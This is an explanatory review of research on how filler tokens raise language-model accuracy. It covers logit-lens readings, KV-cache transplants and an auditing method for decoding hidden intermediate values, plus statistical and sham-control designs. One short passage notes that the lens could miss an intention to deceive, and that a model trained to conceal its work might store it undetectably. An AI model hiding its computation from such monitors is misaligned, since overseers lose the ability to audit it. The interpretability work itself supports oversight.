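Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within a single model. Baherwani and colleagues reached most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various providers, and could not control how each provider ran them. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it solved 90.6% of the same multiplication problems without filler, compared with 99.3% through OpenRouter.

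### The models marked with an asterisk

The largest gain in the table, 30 points for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is one of the least reliable. Models sometimes write out their reasoning despite being told to answer at once, especially on hard problems. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers. The remaining answers came disproportionately from easy problems, which raised the score even if the model had not improved at arithmetic.

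For most models, supplying the start of the answer prevented them from writing out their reasoning, as in Greenblatt's experiments. The companies behind Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow this. When asked to produce the count itself, Opus 4.6 wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies, leaving roughly one problem in ten to score.

Baherwani and colleagues could test Opus 4.5 both with and without supplying the start of its answer. When the model was free to reason, it did so on 61% of the arithmetic problems and got 67.4% of the others right. It almost never reasoned when they supplied the start of the answer, and its accuracy was 57.0%. Selection alone can therefore add about ten points, and probably more for a model that reasons as often as Opus 4.6.

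### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, including counting. Nearly all of them helped Opus 4.5, and none reduced its accuracy, but the best choice depended on the task. For example, random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication.

The effect of filler varied much more for Qwen3-235B. Every kind helped it count the variables in computer code, and none helped with arithmetic. On multiplication, the effect depended on both the kind of filler and the number of solved examples. With no examples, random numbers and the digits of pi did the most harm. With five or ten examples, the kinds that had been most harmful became the most helpful, and those that had been helpful ranked lowest.

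The examples probably matter because they contain the filler too. A model given a question followed by unexplained random numbers may treat them as part of the problem. After ten examples with the same random numbers, it can distinguish them from the problem. This would explain why harmful filler stops being harmful, but not why it becomes the best kind.

The reversal also rests on fairly small differences. With 100 filler tokens and no examples, the standard deviation of the gains across the 17 kinds of filler was 5.2 points. With ten examples it was 1.2, and the average gain was 0.8, so chance could easily affect the ranking, although the similar ranking with five examples makes it more believable. At another filler length, all 17 kinds improved performance with ten examples, by 2.1 points on average, while 13 of them reduced it with no examples.

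*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) also found that the type of filler matters in smaller open models. It tested spaces, line breaks, tabs, dots, dashes and padding tokens on multiple-choice questions, and reports gains of up to 12.4 points. SmolLM, a very small model, did best with dots on one test and with line breaks on the other. More than 64 padding tokens severely reduced accuracy in three of the four models. Models this small should fall below the ability level at which Greenblatt began to see gains, so these results may reflect something other than computation on the question. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result from many combinations of model, filler and length, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

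The effect of the filler's position gives a clearer hint about how filler works. Baherwani and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the word "pause" repeatedly, either before or after the question. On multiplication, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.7% with filler after the question, but only to 73.4% with filler before it. On arithmetic, filler after the question raised accuracy by 6.7 points, while filler before it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Brauer and colleagues saw the same dependence on position in open-weight models. If filler worked mainly by putting the model into a better general state, it should have helped in both positions.

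Opus 4.5 did slightly better still when it wrote the filler itself, reaching 82.0% on multiplication. In another experiment, filler helped it meet a simple hidden condition on its answers without losing accuracy on its main task.

### Looking for the source of the gain

Anthropic does not publish the weights of its models, so Baherwani and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-235B instead. On the variable-counting task, a list of animals helped the model a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. Fifty tokens of animals followed by fifty of Fibonacci numbers kept most of the gain from animals. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone, so the start of the filler seems to matter most.

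They then ran the model with Fibonacci numbers, but replaced the vectors at the filler positions with those from a run with animals. Doing this at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy. At layer 50 it recovered about half, and from layer 70 onwards it recovered none.

The early part of this result is less informative than the later decline. At the first layer, a vector contains little besides the identity and position of its token, so replacing all of the vectors there is nearly the same as giving the model the animals to begin with. The later decline probably means that by layer 70, the answer position has already received the information it uses from the filler.

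Baherwani and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's vectors. Given the average of the layer 75 vectors across the filler, the probe was right 70.0% of the time when the filler was animals and 54.7% when it was Fibonacci numbers, compared with 20% for guessing. The filler positions therefore held information about the particular question, and the more helpful filler held more of it. A probe cannot show that the model used this information.

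On multiplication problems with no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B got 57.3% right without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. It still got 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from drawing on any earlier text, so the filler tokens can't have been used to work on the problem here. In a separate set of runs with a lower baseline, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with ordinary filler and to 48.8% with blocked filler.

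We can't assume that this result holds for every model. Counting raised Opus 4.5's score by ten points, but it did not help Qwen3-235B on the same problems once Qwen had ten examples. Opus 4.5 also gained little from filler placed before the question. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the blocking test on Opus 4.5, so it remains possible that the two models gain from filler for different reasons.

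### Attempts to train a lasting benefit

A model that gains only a little from filler might learn to gain more with further training. Baherwani and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-235B. The model chose its own filler before answering, and training rewarded only correct answers. On multiplication, it soon settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie). On arithmetic, its choices were still changing late in training.

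The training made the model better at multiplication, but not at using filler. With no examples and no filler, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. On 10,000 problems after training, the model got 73.6% right with random numbers as filler and 73.2% without, a difference smaller than its standard error. The NATO alphabet, which had raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training, lowered it by 1.7 afterwards. The model's preference for these words persisted without any sign that it contributed to success, so it may have been a habit that didn't help.

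Training increased the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a problem would be right, but barely changed the accuracy of a single attempt. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers, but acknowledge they have no direct evidence for this. More varied answers across attempts would produce the same pattern.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-235B to imitate Opus 4.5, using filler that Opus 4.5 had written before its answers. They tried counting and dots, and trained either on the whole output or on the answer alone. The model learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. This is not surprising, because whatever Opus 4.5 computes at those positions doesn't appear in the text, so Qwen3-235B had nothing useful to copy. The training methods that worked on smaller models used intermediate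 results as targets, which neither of these attempts did.

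## What the model holds at the filler positions

The filler is the same for every question, but the vectors at the filler positions can differ, and anyone with a model's weights can record them. Brauer and colleagues recorded them in DeepSeek V3 and in Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### Four tasks with known steps

They chose questions whose intermediate values they knew in advance, so that they could look for those values inside the model. The table shows accuracy without and with filler:

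| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | Atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana, in India | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations use made-up variable names and random numbers, so the model has no facts to recall. In one example, bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The model has to compute 100, then 79, then 158, then 129. The list also includes other variables as distractions. Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version. Every length of filler gave a significant gain on this task, so the result does not depend on picking the best length.

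Each step in the equations depends on the one before, but DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems without filler, so the chain fits within its layers. The filler probably makes the steps more reliable rather than adding more steps.

The small gain on two-fact addition is the difference between two larger changes. With counting as filler, DeepSeek V3 corrected 135 of its wrong answers on 1,500 questions, but it also got wrong some questions it had previously got right.

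Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. It could also write the filler itself. When it wrote a count to 25 before answering, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%, excluding attempts in which it didn't follow the format. But Qwen 3 480B, another large open-weight model, gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

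### From the question to the dots to the answer

In both models, 70 to 90% of the attention weight at the answer position goes to the instructions and solved examples at the top of the prompt, with or without filler. The filler changes how the model divides the rest. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question receives 3 to 4% in that layer, while ten dots receive 13% and a hundred dots receive 18%.

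In the middle layers, the dots put 5 to 12% of their attention on the question. Later dots also put about a fifth of their attention on earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay that passes information from the question to the dots and then to the answer.

Attention weights show where a position could get information, but not what it gets or whether that affects the answer. To find out, the researchers had to read the vectors at the dots and then change them.

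### Reading a vector with the logit lens

A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the same conversion to a vector from any layer and any position:

probabilities = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here h is the vector, norm rescales it as the model does after its last layer, and W is the matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. If a dot's vector in layer 50 gives "77" a higher score than any other number, the model has probably stored something about 77 there. The method is less reliable in early layers, where vectors may not yet be in a form this conversion works on.

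Brauer and colleagues applied the lens to two-fact addition with ten dots. For the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, they checked at each layer and position whether the top-scoring number was the first fact, the second fact or the sum. Each value was clearest in a different place:

| Value | Clearest position | Layer | Top-scoring number in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% of examples |
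| Second fact | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | The answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact appears early in the filler region, the second appears later, and the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. The model stores results at the label as well as at the dots, although the label is the same for every question and so gives the model no more information than a dot does.

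When the model answered incorrectly, the filler positions usually still held both facts but not the sum. Across the whole filler region, the sum was one of the two top-scoring numbers in 22% of the examples that DeepSeek V3 got right and 2% of those it got wrong. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11% and 0.7%.

Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a model with the correct sum at the answer position in its last layer would normally output it. The presence of both facts is more informative, because it means the model recalled the numbers but failed to add them. When the model answered questions about capital cities incorrectly, the name of the right city was harder to find, so in some cases the model had probably not recalled it.

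The lens also shows how work at the dots differs from written reasoning. On the equations, Brauer and colleagues compared 500 examples with no filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written steps. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as they did without filler, but across many positions instead of one. The model therefore seems to spread its usual single pass over more positions, as we would expect from the limit on depth. This is a visual comparison on one task, so it doesn't prove that the two methods are fundamentally different.

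### Copying one question's filler into another

To test whether the model uses the values that the lens finds, Brauer and colleagues copied the filler's part of the KV cache from one run into another, which they call a transplant. This is a form of activation patching, the method of copying internal values between runs that Baherwani and colleagues used with animals and Fibonacci numbers.

Suppose the target question is the atomic number of silicon plus 93 (14 + 93 = 107), and the donor question is Mozart's age at death plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128). The model processes both questions with the same dots. In every layer, the researchers then replace the keys and values at the target's dots with the donor's, and let the model answer. The visible text is still about silicon, but if the model takes the fact from the dots, 128 should become more likely.

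On 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer moved from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model switched to the donor's answer 13% of the time, and 22% of the time when it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

A transplant also worked when the model had calculated the value instead of recalling it. On 409 pairs of equation problems, the donor's answer rose from 236th place to 15th. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but became the donor's in only 6%. Most changes therefore spoiled the original calculation without replacing it with the donor's, possibly because the target question was still in the cache and gave the model two conflicting sources.

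The most precise test used two-fact addition with 50 dots. The donor and target questions shared one element and differed in the other, and the researchers transplanted only some of the 53 filler positions (the dots and a few neighbouring tokens). The results for the first fact were:

| Positions transplanted | Places the donor's answer rose | Outright switches |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
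| The 12 where the lens often found the first fact | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0% |

Twelve positions thus produced 93% of the effect. For the second fact, 16 positions produced 85%. This is strong evidence that the logit lens had found the positions from which the model gets the two numbers. It also rules out the idea that the dots help only by their presence, since these dots differed only in what the model had stored there. It does not measure how much of the gain in accuracy depends on those stored numbers.

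### Decoding the values without knowing them

The readings above compare each vector with a known value. A person auditing a model would not usually know which value to look for, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that needs neither the correct values nor any training. It has four stages:

1. Record the vector at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each vector in the second half of the model. From each token's probability, subtract its average over all examples at that layer and position. This removes tokens that score highly whatever the question is, such as punctuation.
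3. Add up each token's scores over all those layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what numbers or things the first model was thinking about. The judge does not see the question or the answer.

One published example of the lists the judge works with begins with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5", "Np" and "Californ" appear a little further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so "Californ" may also reflect the calculation.

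The next table shows how often the correct value was among the top two candidates. The first column of results uses the tokens without a judge, and the others use two Anthropic models as judges. For two-fact addition, both facts had to appear among the candidates.

| Task and model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
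| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Letter of a name, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Letter of a name, Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

With the better judge, the method recovered 82 to 94% of the values, compared with 35 to 85% without a judge. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly, and they are lower under a stricter test. On one-fact addition, Sonnet's first guess was right 84% of the time.

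A judge could do well by guessing what such tasks usually involve, so the researchers ran three controls. First, they gave the judge the list from a different question. Its accuracy fell to about 1%, which rules out general guessing. Next, they kept only the numbers in the lists for two-fact addition. Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 fell from 82% to 36%, almost the same as with no judge. Finally, they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, and accuracy fell to 39%. On Kimi K2, the last two controls reduced accuracy from 90% to 73% and 28%, respectively.

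Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge only chooses among numbers already in the list. That seems mostly right, but in the last control the judge could often name both numbers when neither was in the list, presumably by converting element names to atomic numbers. In two-fact addition the names come from the question, so finding "boron" at a dot shows only that the model carried the word forward. The result without a judge is therefore the safer measure for this task.

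The equations avoid this problem because they contain no helpful words. The computed value of the middle variable (79 in the example) was among the top five numbers 95% of the time, while the prompt value it is computed from (50) was among them only 22% of the time. The filler positions therefore held computed results much more clearly than values copied from the prompt.

### What these readings can miss

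All four tasks have intermediate values with short names, such as numbers, cities or elements. The logit lens can find these because it translates a vector into tokens. It would have more trouble with a plan, a probability distribution or an intention to deceive, and it cannot detect work done in attention patterns or in parts of a vector that don't affect token scores. The models also had no reason to hide what they were computing, whereas a model trained to conceal its work might store it in a form that the lens cannot decode.

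Brauer and colleagues also analyzed the internals of only a few models, studying two in depth and Kimi K2.5 on one task. They could not include Claude, Gemini or GPT because those models' weights are not public. Most of the analysis used compressed versions of the models, but a less compressed version of DeepSeek V3 gave much the same result on two-fact addition. Each of the three values also appeared in exactly the same place under a different kind of lens.

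### Gains without work on the question

The rival account is that filler changes the model's general state but isn't used to work on the particular question. The best evidence for this comes from Shi and colleagues, who put slashes before the question and found that they drew attention away from the other text in a regular way in the first layer, but not in the second or third.

Their method for getting a similar benefit without slashes therefore works in the first layer's feed-forward step, where it moves near-zero values outwards by random amounts. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the two approaches gave similar gains:

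| Model | Neither | Slashes | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

The last column has no extra positions, so extra computation at filler positions cannot explain its results. Shi and colleagues suggest that the change helps because digits, operators and conjunctions have more near-zero values than other words, even though digits, operators and conjunctions matter more for reasoning. This is only a correlation, and they offer it as one possible explanation.

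The gains are also small, and one percentage point on this test is five problems. When Shi and colleagues compared kinds of filler, they tried several lengths and reported the best, which tends to exaggerate small gains. Even the best number of question marks lowered accuracy in three of six models. The direct method has its own settings, and poor choices lowered accuracy.

The position of the slashes also mattered. In one model, they helped only between the instructions and the question. At the end of the prompt, they reduced accuracy from 72.4% to zero because the model carried on writing slashes. In the prompts that Brauer and colleagues used, the word "Answer:" comes after the dots and signals the model to stop, which explains why their findings look like the opposite.

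*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* reports a similar effect in smaller models. Filler worked much better just before "Answer:" than just after it, where the models were more likely to continue the filler.

That work tests the same kind of filler as the studies of larger models, but it gives only weak evidence about what happens at the filler positions. Its main argument that these positions do meaningful work is that they put attention on relevant words. Gemma 3 4B answered one multiple-choice question about muscle chemistry incorrectly without filler and correctly with 16 spaces. In layer 23 of 34, the spaces put a lot of attention on the correct option. But across the full set of questions, the same 16 spaces lowered Gemma's accuracy from 60.0% to 57.5%, so a single correct answer after the spaces is weak evidence that they helped.

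The same paper tracked OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, through its training. For most of pretraining, adding 64 line breaks made the model worse at science questions. The line breaks began to help slightly near the end of pretraining, and they raised its score by about one point throughout the later instruction tuning. The model may have learned to compute at the line breaks, or it may only have learned to keep them from disrupting its answers.

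### Attention sinks and registers

Filler could also serve as a harmless target for attention. A position's attention weights add up to one, so the position must attend to something even when no earlier token is useful. In such cases, many models put much of the attention on the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) defines an attention sink as a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention even though it carries little meaning.

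Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks stop a model from mixing its information too much. Lee (2025) compares this mixing to stirring paints together until only one colour is left, in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*. Mixing is hard to avoid because softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. If most of the weight goes to a sink that contributes almost nothing, the other vectors can stay distinct.

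A row of dots might serve as an extra sink. This would explain why the answer position shifts its attention from the question to the dots, even if the dots hold nothing about the question. However, the model can already use the first token as a sink, so it isn't clear why more would help. A sink like the first token also cannot explain the transplants, where differences in the dots' vectors between questions change the answer. The first token's vector is the same for every question because that token cannot draw on the question.

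Some sinks seem to carry general information that affects the output, according to recent evidence cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text. The paper also describes a related finding in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. A few tokens in these models have unusually large vectors, so researchers added register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and give the model a separate place for such vectors. Developers add registers before training, as they do pause tokens, so registers are not direct evidence about ordinary dots. But they suggest that a blank token can absorb attention and store information at the same time.

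### How the two accounts fit together

The filler's position separates the two accounts more clearly than the size of the gains. A token can't affect the vectors at earlier positions, so slashes before a question can change the vectors at every word of it, but dots after the question can't change any of them. The mechanism Shi and colleagues describe therefore can't have improved how DeepSeek V3 processed the questions themselves. At most, the dots could have shifted the model's state at the positions that follow them.

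Work at the filler positions explains why filler helped on Brauer and colleagues' tasks only when it came after the question, why the lens found computed values at those positions, and why the transplants changed the answers. A general change in the model's state explains none of these results, but it does explain why Shi and colleagues' models improved with slashes placed where they could not work on the question, and with no added tokens. It may also explain why Qwen3-235B still showed a gain when Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from drawing on earlier text.

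The explanation based on slashes may not apply to every kind of filler. Shi and colleagues argue that repeated tokens help because their value vectors are nearly identical, so they push every word of the question in about the same direction. Repeating "he" 55 times also helped, while a random sentence did not. But DeepSeek V3 gained about as much from counting and from the alphabet, where every token is different, as from dots.

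Results with scrambled filler suggest that both effects occur in the same model. Brauer and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V3 on one-fact addition using numbers and letters in jumbled order as filler. Accuracy still rose above the score without filler, but it levelled off about ten points lower than with the same sequences in order. The jumbled filler gave the model just as many positions to work with, so the difference must come from how the sequence itself affected the model.

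## How to test whether a token or a ritual does real work

Jumbled filler helped DeepSeek V3 less than ordered filler, but that comparison alone cannot explain the gain, because jumbling both changes the order of the tokens and makes the text look odd. Researchers can learn more by combining several controls that each change something different.

A gain could come from the model working on the question at the filler positions, a general change in the model's state, a cue about how to respond, or chance. It makes sense to check for chance first, because the other explanations matter only if the gain is real.

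### Paired statistics and McNemar's test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions without filler and then answers the same questions with a row of dots. With these invented numbers, its score rises from 500 to 540:

| | Right with dots | Wrong with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Right without dots | 420 | 80 |
| Wrong without dots | 120 | 380 |

With the dots, 120 wrong answers turned right and 80 right answers turned wrong. The other 800 questions had the same outcome both times, so they are no evidence of a difference. McNemar's test therefore uses only the 200 that changed. If dots make no difference, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, the statistic is

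χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 200 = 8

If the dots made no difference, a result at least this uneven would occur in about 0.5% of experiments (p ≈ 0.005).

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to compare answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 39² / 200, or about 7.6, and p ≈ 0.006. When few answers change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight wrong answers and breaks one right answer. Nine fair coins would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time.

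Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the scores of 500 and 540 came from two separate sets of 1,000 questions, p would be about 0.07. Greenblatt used paired t-tests in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* because a model tends to solve the same problems with and without filler. On the invented numbers, a paired t-test gives almost the same p-value as McNemar's test.

The total number of changes also matters. If 320 answers had turned right and 280 had turned wrong, the gain would still be 40 questions, but χ² would be only 2.7 and p about 0.10. Some changes have nothing to do with filler, because models often generate tokens partly at random. Running the test twice without filler shows how many answers change anyway.

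DeepSeek V3's gain from counting on two-fact addition is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Brauer and colleagues report p ≈ 0.0005 from McNemar's test. Since 135 answers changed from wrong to right, this p-value implies that slightly more than 80 changed from right to wrong.

A low p-value doesn't explain a gain, and it can mislead if the researcher has tried many kinds of filler. If 17 kinds are all useless and each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 58%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by 17, which gives about 0.003. The invented result would no longer be significant at that threshold. The researcher can instead choose the best filler on one set of questions and test it on a new set.

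The two conditions must also cover the same questions. Discarding answers that contain written reasoning can leave them with different questions, which is why Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic is unreliable.

### What each explanation predicts

Once a gain has held up on new questions, the other three explanations make different predictions:

| Control | Work on the question | General change of state | Cue |
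|---|---|---|---|
| Put the filler before the question | No gain | Gain can remain | Gain can remain |
| Scramble the filler | Gain remains, unless the disorder disrupts the model | Gain may depend on the tokens | Smaller gain if the familiar order was the cue |
| Match the number of tokens | Similar gains from different filler | Gain may depend on the tokens | Gain depends on what the filler looks like |
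| Stop the filler from drawing on the question | No gain | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Transplant filler states from another question | Answer shifts towards the other question's | No such shift | No such shift |

None of these controls is decisive alone, partly because a model can gain in more than one way at once.

### Controls that change the text

The easiest control is to move the filler in front of the question, which can be done even with models whose weights are private. The model still reads the same filler, but it can't use those positions to work on a question that comes later. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 lost most or all of their gain when the filler was moved, but the models that Shi and colleagues tested improved with filler in front.

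If moving the filler before the question removes the gain, the filler was not helping merely by changing how the model processed the question. But filler after the question also separates the question from the answer, and it may absorb attention that the answer position would otherwise give to less useful text. Moving the filler would remove these effects too, so the control can't distinguish them from real computation.

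Scrambling the tokens changes their order but keeps the same tokens and number of positions. If only the number of positions matters, accuracy should stay the same. If accuracy falls, the order matters, but the model may still have used the positions for computation. The unfamiliar sequence could interfere with that computation, or the model could treat it as part of the problem.

A broader version of this control compares many kinds of filler. Baherwani and colleagues summarise the results with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gains divided by the size of the average gain. A low value means that all kinds help by about the same amount, as expected if extra computation is what matters. In one set of multiplication tests on Qwen3-235B with ten solved examples, the average gain across 17 kinds of filler was 2.1 points and the standard deviation was 0.5, so the coefficient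 was about 0.2. In another set, the average gain was almost zero, which raised the coefficient to 7.4 and made it meaningless.

A low coefficient does not prove that the model worked on the question. Every kind of filler also moves the answer further from the question, and any benefit from that added distance would also be similar for all fillers.

Comparisons between kinds of filler are fair only if the lengths match when measured in tokens rather than words. "Pause" may be one token, while a large Fibonacci number takes several. Counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens, so it provides roughly twice as many positions as 100 single-token words. Baherwani and colleagues used the model's own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, to make all their sequences about equally long.

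Length matching is especially useful for repeated questions. Leviathan and colleagues saw no benefit when dots replaced the second copy of a question. They also found that models were often much better at finding a name in a list with three copies than with two. To test whether that further gain comes from rereading, a researcher could keep two copies and replace the third with dots.

If dots don't help, that shows only that this model could not use dots on this task. The same number of positions might help with a different filler or a newer model.

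### Controls inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can leave the text unchanged and block specific routes for information inside the model. For example, they can use a mask to set selected attention weights to zero, so that no information from the question reaches the filler tokens. If the filler improves the model's answers because the model works on the question at those positions, the improvement should disappear.

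Baherwani and colleagues did this with Qwen3-235B on multiplication, using counting as filler and no solved examples. Each row of the table comes from a separate set of runs:

| What the filler could not draw on | No filler | Ordinary filler | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Other filler tokens | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
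| Any earlier text | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |

The model kept most of its gain when Baherwani and colleagues blocked either route. Blocking the question lowered the score by only about one point, whereas stopping the filler tokens from drawing on each other lowered it by 2.7. The researchers suggest that the filler tokens build on one another, but the evidence is weak because the score without filler varied by almost two points between sets of runs, even though that condition had not changed.

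They also measured the log-probability of the correct answer, which can detect an improvement too small to change the model's reply. In a related set of runs, filler raised this log-probability by 0.630 normally and by 0.641 when the filler could not draw on earlier text, which agrees with the accuracy results. But the log-probability can rise without accuracy improving. With ten examples and digits of pi as filler, it rose by 0.329 while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.8%.

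If the gain remains with the mask in place, it can't depend on the route that the mask blocks. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, because the model wasn't trained with such gaps in its attention and the mask itself may have disrupted the model. Researchers can test for this disruption by masking an equally large piece of irrelevant text and checking whether accuracy falls by as much.

A transplant, like those Brauer and colleagues carried out on DeepSeek V3, replaces the values stored at the filler positions with those from another question, the donor, without changing what information those positions can access. A general change of state or a cue should be about the same for every question, so neither would move the answer towards the donor question's. But a shift towards the donor's answer doesn't show how much of the gain in accuracy depends on the stored values.

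Transplants can also give a clear negative result. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models that reason in vectors instead of words. One of them, LVR, which answers questions about images, scored 72.00% whether it used its own reasoning vectors, vectors from images altered to mislead it, or zeros. Its answers therefore hardly depended on those vectors. In a model that reasons in ordinary text, accuracy fell from 70.67% to 35.33% when the researchers made a similar swap, replacing its reasoning with reasoning from misleading inputs.

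Another test is to give every question the same internal states. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) ran this test on chemistry models that produce a sequence of vectors before they answer. Overall, sequences tailored to each input worked little better than one learned sequence shared by all inputs, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a general prompt-like effect rather than from reasoning about the particular molecule.

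A researcher could test filler the same way, by averaging the states at each dot over many questions and then substituting those averages on every question. The drop in the gain would show how much of it depended on information about the particular question rather than on something general. Averages may still disrupt the model, but probably less than zeros, which are further from anything it normally processes.

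### Does it matter what the model is told?

Greenblatt's original prompt explained that the filler would give the model "extra space to process the problem". One reader wondered whether this wording made the model act as though a correct answer was expected, in which case the filler itself might be irrelevant. Greenblatt tested this by changing the description for Opus 4.5 on his competition problems, with a count to 300 as the filler:

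| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2% |
| Filler, with the original explanation | 51.1% |
| Filler, with no explanation | 50.4% |
| Filler, described as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The original explanation, but no filler | 45.8% |

Calling the filler a distraction did not lower the score. Among the versions that did not call it a distraction, filler added 5.2 points without the explanation and 5.3 with it. The explanation added 0.6 points when the promised filler was missing and 0.7 when it was present. Each of these two gains is about six problems out of 907 and could easily be chance.

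Baherwani and colleagues got a similar result when they gave the same model the repeated word "pause" as filler. Removing the hint about filler changed its multiplication score from 80.7% to 80.8% and its arithmetic score from 52.5% to 51.7%.

This is good evidence that the description does not cause the gain in Opus 4.5. It doesn't rule out every cue, because the prompt still contains the filler and solved examples that use it. The model might respond to a familiar-looking count even without an explanation. Other models may be more sensitive to the description.

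Another reader objected to lying to the model about filler that never came, and suggested telling it the true chance of filler instead. The researcher could then add filler to randomly chosen prompts. This would also be a better experiment, because the description would be the same with and without filler.

### Sham and active controls in people

Psychologists have long used the same design to separate the effects of a substance from the effects of what people believe about it. In *Loss of Control Drinking in Alcoholics*, Marlatt, Demming and Reid (1973) gave people either vodka with tonic or tonic alone, and told them it was one or the other regardless of what was in the glass. The participants, who thought they were rating the taste, drank more when they believed the drink contained vodka, whether or not it did. The description affected how much they drank rather than the contents, which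 is the reverse of Greenblatt's result.

The label may matter for rituals too. Brooks and colleagues found that the same acts helped people less when called "random behaviors", though that result still needs independent replication. Researchers who study rituals therefore have to control for both what participants do and what they expect.

The weakest control group does nothing, so it differs from the ritual group in time, effort, attention and expectations. An active control group does a different task that takes about as much time and effort. Lang and colleagues used this kind of control to compare a repeated pattern with an unpredictable one, and found that most of the ritual's apparent effect on anxiety did not depend on repetition.

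A sham control goes further by imitating the treatment so closely that participants can't tell that its supposedly active part is missing. *A Controlled Trial of Arthroscopic Surgery for Osteoarthritis of the Knee* (Moseley et al., 2002) used one to test a common knee operation. The researchers randomly assigned 180 patients to one of two versions of the operation or to a sham, in which surgeons cut the skin but did not treat the joint. Patients who had the real operation reported no less pain and no better function than those who had the sham. Without the sham group, the improvement after surgery would have looked like evidence that the operation worked.

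A sham ritual is harder to design because, for most rituals, nobody knows which part is supposed to be active. Hobson and colleagues' ritual combined hand movements with slow breaths. One sham could keep the breathing and replace the fixed movements with arbitrary ones, while another could keep the movements and let people breathe normally. Each would test only one ingredient. In a sham version of pointing and calling, a worker could point at a blank wall and call out an irrelevant word. This would take as long and feel as formal but would not direct attention to the signal.

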